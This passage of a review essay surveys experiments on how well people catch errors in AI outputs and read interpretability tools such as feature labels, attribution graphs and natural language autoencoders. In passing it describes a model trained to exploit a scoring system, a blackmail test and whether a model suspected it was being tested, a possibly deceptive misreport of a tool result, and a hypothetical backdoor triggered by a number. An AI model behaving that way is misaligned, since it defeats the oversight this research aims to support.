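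There is some evidence that careful review still misses errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal review overlooked a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. An automatic checker found the mistakes and experts then confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held after the corrections. The mistakes seem to have been harder to find than to recognize. We don't know what share of mistakes the internal review caught, because nobody has reported how many others it found.

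Researchers could measure how often mathematicians catch an error in a written proof by starting with proofs that a computer has formally checked. They could change a single step in the written version of some proofs, mix these with unaltered ones, and count how many mathematicians notice the error. The researchers would then know which proofs were correct without relying on anyone's reading.

### Correct steps and the model's route to the answer

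Even a mathematician who caught every error in a proof would learn only whether the proof is correct. In Levy's experiment, the models solved all 15 problems on which the questions were based, so a reviewer who checked the final answers would have been right to approve them all. But people who read the same solutions could hardly tell which sentences had influenced which.

The answer, like the highlighted path through the maze, is right or wrong however the model reached it. James runs 540 meters a week whether the model took the 60 from the problem, from its own second sentence or from a similar exercise in its training data. How the model reached its answer matters when a reviewer wants to predict what it will do with a new problem, or to know whether it declined to blackmail an engineer because blackmail is wrong or because it recognized a test. Every sentence of the model's written reasoning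 could be true without showing the reviewer how it reached its answer or why it declined.

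## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

A description of the model itself might show how it reached its answer when its written reasoning doesn't. Such a description could list the rules the model follows, the weight it gives to each piece of information, or the parts of a picture that influenced it most. In controlled experiments, researchers have given people such explanations and asked them to predict what the model will do, check its output or decide whether to trust it.

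Nearly all of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2024 and use models far simpler than today's language models. One model is a formula with two inputs, and some experiments use rules that the researchers wrote by hand instead of a model. The results are outdated as evidence about AI systems, but they are still useful as evidence about how well people use explanations. Several of the explanations were complete and accurate, so people who struggled with them had trouble reading and applying them.

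### The time it takes to follow a set of rules

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how long people take to check a recommendation against the rules behind it. Participants read a short list of rules describing an imaginary alien's food preferences. One list defined "windy" as the alien coughing or checking the news, and a later rule gave the foods that suit a windy weekend. Participants then saw the alien's behavior and a recommended meal, and said whether the meal followed from the rules. Others did the same task with symptoms and medicines. The study used aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or illness.

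*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up with two more tasks, including predicting the recommendation. The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
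| One more item in a rule's conclusion | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

Each new concept added the most time, but several extra lines together also slowed people down. In the first experiment, people took 26 to 30 seconds longer with ten-line explanations than with two-line ones. Repetition added much less time than new concepts, and its effect was not statistically significant in the follow-up.

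Participants were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the coughing and the news each time instead of using a name such as "windy". The researchers had expected names to save time. Names may have been slower partly because a definition adds a line to read. Another likely reason is that a name works as a single chunk only for people who have learned it, and someone who has just seen "windy" for the first time has to look it up. Tools that label a model's features probably slow new readers in the same way.

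Accuracy hardly changed in either experiment. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, so complexity mostly slowed people down. A reviewer with a fixed number of items to get through may not have the extra time, and would then presumably make more errors. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment, in which 1,000 people worked through models that researchers usually regard as interpretable, but there people's accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

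Another limitation of the alien experiments is that participants could check whether a meal followed from the rules but not whether the rules were any good, so a model that faithfully applied a bad rule would pass.

### A bad rule in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see a bad rule notice its consequences. Across four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. In the main version, the formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the resulting price. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices.

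The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for this unusual combination and added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The reported test statistics imply that seeing the formula had a fairly small harmful effect, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

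People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output, so they had understood it, but they didn't use that understanding to notice when it was wrong. On ordinary apartments, they followed the formula no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box followed that model, although following the formula exactly would have made them more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect two reasons why people who saw the formula did worse. The extra numbers may have distracted them from the unusual apartment, and those who could reproduce the formula's high price may have kept that figure in mind when making their own estimate. The later experiments fit this account. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula did no worse than the others. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message saying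 that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse without the message, but when it was shown, both groups corrected the price more and the difference between them essentially disappeared.

Both remedies are easy to apply, since reviewers could write down their own answer before they see the model's, and software could flag unusual inputs. But the flag only works if someone has first worked out what counts as unusual, which is much of the reviewer's job. Even with these remedies, people who saw the model's formula did no better than people who didn't.

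The researchers themselves benefited from seeing the formula. They noticed that it valued bathrooms unreasonably and used this to design apartments it would misprice. They acknowledge that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. They were looking for an input that would break the formula, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another. An explanation may therefore be more useful to someone investigating a model for weaknesses than to someone reviewing its outputs one at a time.

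### Ruling out every failure

Looking for an input that breaks a set of rules is itself hard. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) studied this with 62 people and a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. A robot had to bring a flag home without running into stationary opponents. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification that limited what the robot could do. A specification was valid only if every plan it allowed would win.

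The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. A specification might require a robot to stay out of an area for the first ten seconds, or to reach a place before the twentieth. Participants saw each specification as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. They could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan in which blue loses.

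On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, and always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 who were familiar with them. Format made no significant difference, although people preferred the English version. That version had no symbols to decode, so the notation can't have been the main problem. Accuracy also didn't depend significantly on the length of the specification, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols.

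Participants were usually right when a specification was valid and usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A winning plan is easy to picture, but finding one was not enough to approve the specification. Participants had to establish that no losing plan existed, whereas a single losing plan was enough to reject it.

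Reviewers face the same asymmetry when they ask whether a model's rules are safe. They can easily think of a case in which the model behaves well, but that case proves little. Lage and colleagues also found that people have trouble reasoning about cases that are not in front of them. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer, and were less accurate, when they had to say whether a changed observation would change the verdict on a recommendation than when they had to work out a recommendation themselves.

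Trained checkers would probably do better than 45%. Nobody in the experiment had practiced this task, and specialists in formal methods usually write specifications rather than hunt for loopholes in them. Siu and colleagues think training in auditing might help more than further training in logic. They also propose showing sample plans next to the rules. But the specifications were shorter than those that all but the simplest mobile robots would need.

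Researchers had often assumed that people could read rules written in temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors. A computer can search for a losing plan far more reliably than a person can, if someone has correctly defined what counts as losing.

### Faults the reader does not suspect

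Unlike the people in the capture-the-flag experiment, reviewers of a trained model often don't know what kind of failure to look for. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognize arthritis in X-rays partly from a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture, because most of the tagged patients in its training data had arthritis. Such a cue is called spurious. The model scores well until it is given X-rays from another hospital.

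In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues like this in training images so they knew which models had the fault. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to a picture switched the model's answer to the associated one more than 85% of the time. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

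Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, scores for how much the model relied on each of several named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
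|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for a cue people did not already suspect. However, without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a neutral median rating of 3, one point below the sound model, while people without explanations gave both models a 4. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but a reviewer who gives a neutral rating has not reported a fault.

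The methods have limits that no reader could overcome. A concept score exists only for concepts that someone thought to test. A heat map can highlight a hospital tag only if the picture contains one, so a reviewer who inspects only untagged X-rays will probably see nothing wrong. Heat maps also produced false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to pictures, the maps partly highlighted it even for models that did not rely on it. All three methods worked poorly when the cue was a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag.

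*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to score explanation methods on how well they do this. Even a good score wouldn't show whether a busy reader would notice the cue.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports a clearly positive result with people. Its 1,150 participants studied pictures along with a model's answers, then predicted the model's answers to new pictures without seeing explanations. One model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but actually relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After 15 training pictures, people who had studied them with the best kind of heat map predicted this model's answers correctly 84% of the time, against 63% for people who had seen no heat maps.

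Two differences from the dog-breed experiment may explain why the participants did so well. Every picture has a background, so they could not miss the cue by inspecting the wrong pictures. They also had to work out how the model decides, rather than give a general opinion of it.

The same heat maps did not help with ordinary mistakes. In another part of the experiment, the model had misclassified half of the pictures. Participants without heat maps correctly predicted its answers 59% of the time in the final session, and the averages for the six heat-map methods ranged from 54% to 63%. None of the methods gave a significant improvement overall. A model's reliance on a single cue, such as snow, is easy to learn from a few heat maps, but mistakes with many different causes may not follow such a simple pattern.

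### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes verifying the answer much easier than solving the task from scratch. They offer this as a general reason why explanations so often fail to help.

The argument can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose a person takes S seconds to solve a task and V seconds to check the model's explanation, and the model is right on a share *a* of the tasks. If the person checks every answer and solves only the tasks where the check fails, the average time per task is

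V + (1 − a) × S

Checking a model's answer first saves time on average only if V, the time the check takes, is less than a × S, where a is the model's accuracy and S is the time it takes to solve the task without the model. Suppose a maze takes five minutes to solve, the path that the model highlights takes ten seconds to trace, and the model is right 80% of the time. A person who traces every path and solves the mazes that the model gets wrong spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 300 = 70 seconds per maze instead of 300. If tracing the path took more than four minutes, ignoring the model would be quicker.

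Fok and Weld contrast the maze with a film review that a model wrongly classifies as positive. The model highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme, which may well have influenced it, but the reviewer later complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. The highlights make the wrong answer look reasonable, and a reader can't tell from them whether the review is positive overall. To find out, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the original task, so V is about as large as S.

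Highlighting works much better for some other questions. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that he was born in Ulm is enough to verify the answer. So whether an explanation is useful depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. Even in a maze, one highlighted path doesn't show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, but the reader would still have to trust that no shorter ones exist.

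Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the model together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit. The other three did, but people did equally well when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the count illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

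*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports a more independent test. Two hundred participants read short biographies and chose each subject's profession from five options, such as surgeon or physician. A model suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the suggestion. The researchers studied overreliance, which here means accepting a wrong suggestion.

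They measured how difficult each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the model's help:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The biographies' scores ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people chose the most popular answer, to 0.66, where 47% did.

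On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people without them. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones, people with highlights may have done slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone who already has a good idea of the answer can use the highlights to see where the model went wrong, while someone who is unsure has nothing to compare them with.

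That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for accepting wrong suggestions (p = 0.039) but not for choosing the right profession (p = 0.118). When the researchers divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the difference was not significant in any of the three groups. They had predicted that highlights would have no effect on easy decisions. Even on the easiest biographies, people who saw the model's wrong suggestions, with or without highlights, made more mistakes than people working alone.

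Zhang and colleagues describe a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance on *harder* mazes. That finding is compatible with the biography result because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes longer to solve, but a highlighted path through it is still easy to trace. No highlight can settle an ambiguous biography, though reading one takes no longer than reading a clear one. This fits well with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations should help most with tasks that are slow to solve and quick to check.

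When a language model's output includes a citation, a line number or a calculation in separate steps, the reviewer has something to trace. This may be why interactive layouts helped students find wrong steps in arithmetic. But Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases. They accept that a faithful description of how a model works may help people debug it or predict where it will fail, as the apartment formula did for the researchers who studied it.

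### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can also make people overestimate how well they understand a model. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which explanations made people trust a model's answers more, in one case regardless of how good the explanations were. If a reviewer stops checking once the model's behavior seems to make sense, a plausible explanation may lead them to stop sooner.

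Explanations can mislead professionals too. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people with machine-learning experience to explore a dataset and a model and answer questions about both. Some had charts from standard interpretability tools, which show how much each input matters. This group spent a fifth as much time on the task as people without the charts, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

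Kaur and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and the question is which small change would reverse that prediction. The passenger was traveling first class, and raising their age to 70 would not reverse it. Someone who glances at a chart of age against survival may still choose that answer and look no further, because older passengers were less likely to survive.

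The researchers had hoped interactive tools would make people think harder. People who used them reported more mental effort, but they too settled for plausible answers that were wrong. Previous experience with machine learning did not prevent this either. Participants who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more skeptical, but this finding was exploratory and does not show that skepticism made them accurate.

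Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment as well. Participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A supervisor therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they understand a model, and would learn more from Colin and colleagues' method of having reviewers predict what the model will do with new inputs and counting how often they are right.

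If explanations sometimes overload people, those with more working memory might benefit more from them. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025) studied a related question, whether people with better working memory want explanations more. They tested how well 215 people remembered the positions of three to six numbers on a grid, then asked how important it was to them to understand an AI system that detects skin cancer, sets car insurance prices or selects social media posts. They expected a positive association but found none in any of the three cases.

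People who want an explanation may not benefit from one, so an employer can't use this result to decide whether to select reviewers with a memory test. Researchers could measure the benefit by giving people the same memory test before the alien task and checking whether high scorers need less extra time for each new concept.

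## How much of an interpretability tool's output can a person read and check?

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models mostly use feature labels, attribution graphs and, since 2026, paragraphs of English that each describe one activation. A person can read any of these, but checking whether it is accurate usually takes an experiment on the model. The English paragraphs for a single answer can also take more than a working day to read.

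### Feature labels

Features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of patterns from a long list:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers train the network to make the sum match the activation while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its value there is above zero. A person or a language model labels the feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly and describing what they have in common.

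An interpretability tool can list more features than one person could realistically check. In 2024, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly two-thirds never fired in a large sample of text, which leaves about 12 million. Crowd workers who check descriptions of individual neurons need about 15 seconds per judgment, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025). At that speed, judging each of the 12 million features once would take one person 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work.

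People with practice can often recognize what a feature responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested themselves on 56 features from a very small language model. They read five snippets of 32 tokens each and had to pick the one on which the feature did not fire. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the snippets came from the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features but below 30% on one in seven.

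Recognizing a feature's theme is easier than predicting its exact values. Paulo and Belrose had earlier tried running a model on predicted feature values instead of the real ones, with mostly negative results.

If a sparse autoencoder has 32 features active on each token, a 1,000-token answer involves up to 32,000 activations. Spending two seconds on the label for each would take a reviewer almost 18 hours. Many of the labels would repeat, and software can rank them, but the reviewer then depends on the ranking.

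Since people can't test millions of labels, researchers usually have a model do it. In *SAEBench* (2025), a judge model reads a label and predicts which of 14 texts the feature is active in. Ten of the texts are random, and the feature is active in the other four. If it is active in none of the random texts, a judge that always answered "no" would be right on 10 of the 14, or 71%.

This also makes agreement rates between people and models harder to interpret. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators each make 450 predictions from feature labels, and the model GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 97.3% of the time. If most of the texts did not activate the feature, two judges could agree on most of them by answering "no". The correlation between the human and model scores was lower, at 0.74.

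Models can also accept many more features as valid than experts do. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, including 103 that the model also accepted. A reviewer who relied on the model's list would therefore be using a list of which the psychologists had rejected 64%, though their consensus is an opinion rather than ground truth.

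Even a label that fits every example can mislead, because the examples only include texts on which the feature fired. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a model wrote new texts to match a feature, and the researchers selected some that failed to make it fire. Human raters, who did not know which texts had failed, compared them with texts on which the feature did fire and called 79% of them indistinguishable. They said the same of 83% of the texts on which it had fired. A reader who fully understands a feature's theme may therefore still be wrong about when it fires. If a feature labeled "deception" never fires in a transcript, that is only weak evidence that the model was not deceptive.

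The list may also lack the feature a reviewer needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained to exploit errors in an automatic scoring system, partly by adding chocolate to recipes. Their sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear feature for the underlying motive.

Readers need some training before they can use these tools' output. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants used a table that showed how often and how strongly each feature fired, and which example activated it most. Their two-hour session included a presentation, a tutorial and a practice exercise before they had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles.

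### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph connects many features, each with its own label. To draw one, researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute built from features, run the result on a prompt, and estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The reader sees a diagram with the words of the prompt at one end, the output at the other, and labeled features in between, connected by arrows showing influence.

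A graph with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features, so readers can't examine every possible connection. They follow the strongest arrows, group features that seem to do the same job, and try to describe the route from prompt to output. They also have to trust the features' labels. If a route passes through five features and each label has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%, assuming the errors are independent.

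In 2025, Anthropic reported that attribution graphs had given its researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt only tens of words long. A person can read a 40-word prompt in about 10 seconds, so if its graph takes three hours to understand, that is roughly 1,000 times as long. If failed attempts also take three hours, each satisfying insight takes 12 hours of work. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, so the one-quarter figure doesn't measure how often they were right.

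More recent projects try to save time by having models explain the graphs. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes summaries of three kinds of analysis, including graphs of this sort. Eighteen computer science students used the displays and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices averaged 95% and the most experienced students averaged 100%, in sessions of about an hour.

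Those scores measure whether the students understood the displays and summaries, not whether they could tell when one was false. Some summaries contained false statements. An automatic checker compared 667 claims with the underlying data and confirmed 628 of them, or 94%. For the three graph displays, it confirmed 96% to 98%. But the checker only tested whether the summary matched the graph, so a summary that repeated a wrong feature label from the graph could still pass. For some of the less concrete claims, the checker was the same model that had written the summary.

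Researchers test whether a route through the graph is real by switching off the features on it and seeing whether the output changes. When Eidt and Feldhus did this on several prompts, the output changed much more than when they switched off random features. People may be worse at choosing such experiments than at reading graphs. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two annotators scored AI agents' explanations of a model's internal mechanisms. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.80 out of 1 on the quality of the descriptions, but only 0.46 on whether the agents' plans for testing the explanations were sound. The researchers decided not to use the second score as an official measure.

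Neither project gives a new figure for how often a human reader gets useful insight from a graph, so it is hard to tell how much the 2025 numbers have improved.

### Activations translated into English

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, remove the need to interpret features or arrows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves of the pair from copies of the model they want to study. One copy writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the other, which keeps only the model's earlier layers, tries to rebuild the activation from them. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

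loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the share of variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the pair does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the rebuilt activations miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

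The loss doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. They are readable mainly because of how training begins. Another Claude model reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. Both copies first learn from these guesses, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then improve through reinforcement learning. In some early runs without this preparation, the text became garbled even as the score rose.

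Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the guesses matter, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one autoencoder on ordinary guesses and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. When a model graded the autoencoders' claims about the text, it rated only 7.6% of the first's claims as true, and 0.7% of the second's. Yet the two recovered almost the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68, possibly because even the false explanations usually quoted the last word correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

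A far higher share of the claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 are true, so those percentages don't apply to it. The experiment still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from explanations that are nearly all false.

### Which claims to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often explanations made false claims by checking them against the text the model had been reading. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned.

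Anthropic therefore advises reading the explanations for their themes. This is sensible, but it makes the explanations less useful to a reviewer, who often needs the details. For example, "the model is thinking about file permissions" is more likely to be true than "the model plans to delete the log", but only the second would be a reason to intervene.

Claims that the autoencoder repeats across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true than claims it makes only once. Repetition is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, though, because neighboring activations are similar and may lead the autoencoder to make the same mistake.

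A claim that does not match the activation should contribute little to the reconstruction, so one test is to delete a claim from the explanation and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. But the results for individual explanations were too noisy for a reviewer to rely on, and false claims on the right subject also helped the reconstruction.

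All of these measurements concern claims about the text. Nobody has shown that the same patterns hold for claims about what the model intends or suspects, which a safety reviewer cares about most.

For these, the researchers look for evidence from other methods. In the calculator case, the explanations suggested that the model had reported its own earlier result of 491 instead of the tool's 492, and the attribution graph supported this.

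The graph is less useful for checking whether the model planned to deceive. The researchers concluded that it did not, because the explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. That conclusion depends mostly on the explanations at earlier tokens not mentioning deception, and an explanation can leave things out.

Another way to check an explanation is to edit it. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet about a carrot, the explanation suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's state at that one token. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method works only about half the time, but when it works, it shows that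 the explanation captured something the model was using.

The most convincing check in the paper used training data, which a person can read without trusting the autoencoder. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

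### Reading the explanations for one answer

An autoencoder of this kind produces a separate explanation for every token. At 150 words per explanation, a 1,000-token answer comes with 150,000 words of explanation, which would take 10.5 hours to read at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute. The answer itself is about 750 words long and takes three minutes to read.

The published explanations are longer than that. The one for the rabbit couplet is about 230 words long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the usual output is around 500 tokens, or perhaps 375 words. The table gives the reading time for each length.

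| Words per explanation | All 1,000 tokens | 50 sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10.5 hours | 32 minutes |
| 230 | 16.1 hours | 48 minutes |
| 375 | 26.3 hours | 79 minutes |

These times assume that a person is reading ordinary prose at a normal pace. The explanations are dense, partly false and full of invented quotations, and their writing gets worse during training. Checking each claim against the transcript would take much longer.

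Computing power limits how many tokens researchers can explain, but human reading time is a much tighter limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run the autoencoder on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If each explanation is 230 words long, a person would need about 160 hours to read the explanations for a transcript of that length.

Sampling makes the reading manageable but can miss things. To look for signs that a model suspected a test, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the explanations for those tokens. In the blackmail test, this found suspicion less often than reading the model's written reasoning did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the passage that mentioned a test was a small part of them. If such a passage takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 random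 tokens have only a 28% chance of including any of it. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the passage did not mention the suspicion.

A reviewer who read the explanation for every token would still have covered only one layer of the model. For the model trained to exploit its scoring system, an autoencoder applied near the middle layer produced explanations that referred to this motive. Explanations from an autoencoder applied two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the motive.

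### Why a short explanation has to leave something out

A better tool could reduce the number of false claims, but no tool can fit everything about a complicated model into a short explanation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this that he calls the complexity gap theorem. He treats the model as a function f, which turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that tries to predict those outputs. The complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The theorem can be put as follows:

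if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

If g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then f would be no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption.

This result is weak by itself because one disagreement among trillions of inputs is enough to satisfy it. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on Rao's paper, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation of the model might be right about every scan a clinic will ever see and fail only on physically impossible ones. Rao also proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

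Exceptions to an explanation matter more when someone may be looking for them. A model might follow its safety rules unless the prompt contains a particular 20-digit number. "It follows its safety rules" would then be a short explanation and correct for almost every input, but it would omit the fact a reviewer most needs. The essay makes a similar point about adversaries, who can choose inputs for which the explanation fails.

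Rao's theorem does not apply directly to natural language autoencoders, because a paragraph about one activation does not predict the model's outputs. But counting bits leads to a similar conclusion. At about one bit per character, 230 words of English carry roughly 1,400 bits, while an activation stored as 4,000 8-bit numbers can hold 32,000. Many different activations must therefore share the same description. Much of what the paragraph omits may be noise, but a reader can't tell from the paragraph whether it is.

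Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations and measured again how well the activation could be reconstructed from them. Translating an explanation into French or shuffling its points made little difference, which suggests that the information is in the meaning of the words and not in a hidden code. Condensing it to two or three sentences substantially reduced the share of variance recovered. A supervisor could save reviewers time by giving them summaries, but the summaries would leave out still more of the activation.

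### Tests with human readers

Very few experiments have measured how accurately experts read these outputs. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test comes closest, but its only participants were the researchers themselves. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team read 186 explanations, judged whether each one expressed awareness of a test, and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grader classifies the text as people do, but not that the model was aware of anything.

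Researchers also sometimes exclude the readers who do worst. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five images for each of two features and described what made the feature fire. One feature responded to bare tree branches and the other to water. The researchers removed participants who gave only vague answers for both, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". This is reasonable for measuring how well a careful reader can do, but in practice some reviewers will also have no idea what a feature means.

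Experiments with non-experts have mostly tested learning. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows which words a model's activations are closest to at each layer. Users can drag an activation from one prompt into another and see whether the output changes. In one example, an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris. Sixty-one people used either this tool or an established one that teaches how language models are built, and none of them had to find a fault in a model. A comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive, but the PatchLens group found the work less mentally demanding. Twenty-one of its 32 members wrote their own prompts, compared with one of 29 in the other group.

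An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students came closer to real investigation. Nine of the ten who finished found behavior that looked interesting, but they struggled to design experiments to test whether it was general. One student produced too many graphs to look at.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) tests a tool that infers what a training process rewarded and picks sample outputs to illustrate it. People who read these samples chose the correct objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the samples were chosen at random, which is about the same as guessing. The participants read outputs from different stages of training rather than descriptions of the model's internal state.

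Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a more systematic set of tests. Readers would predict what a model does on new inputs, identify the cause of its errors, suggest fixes and write their own explanations, which the experimenters would compare for agreement. For the prediction task, the usefulness of an explanation is

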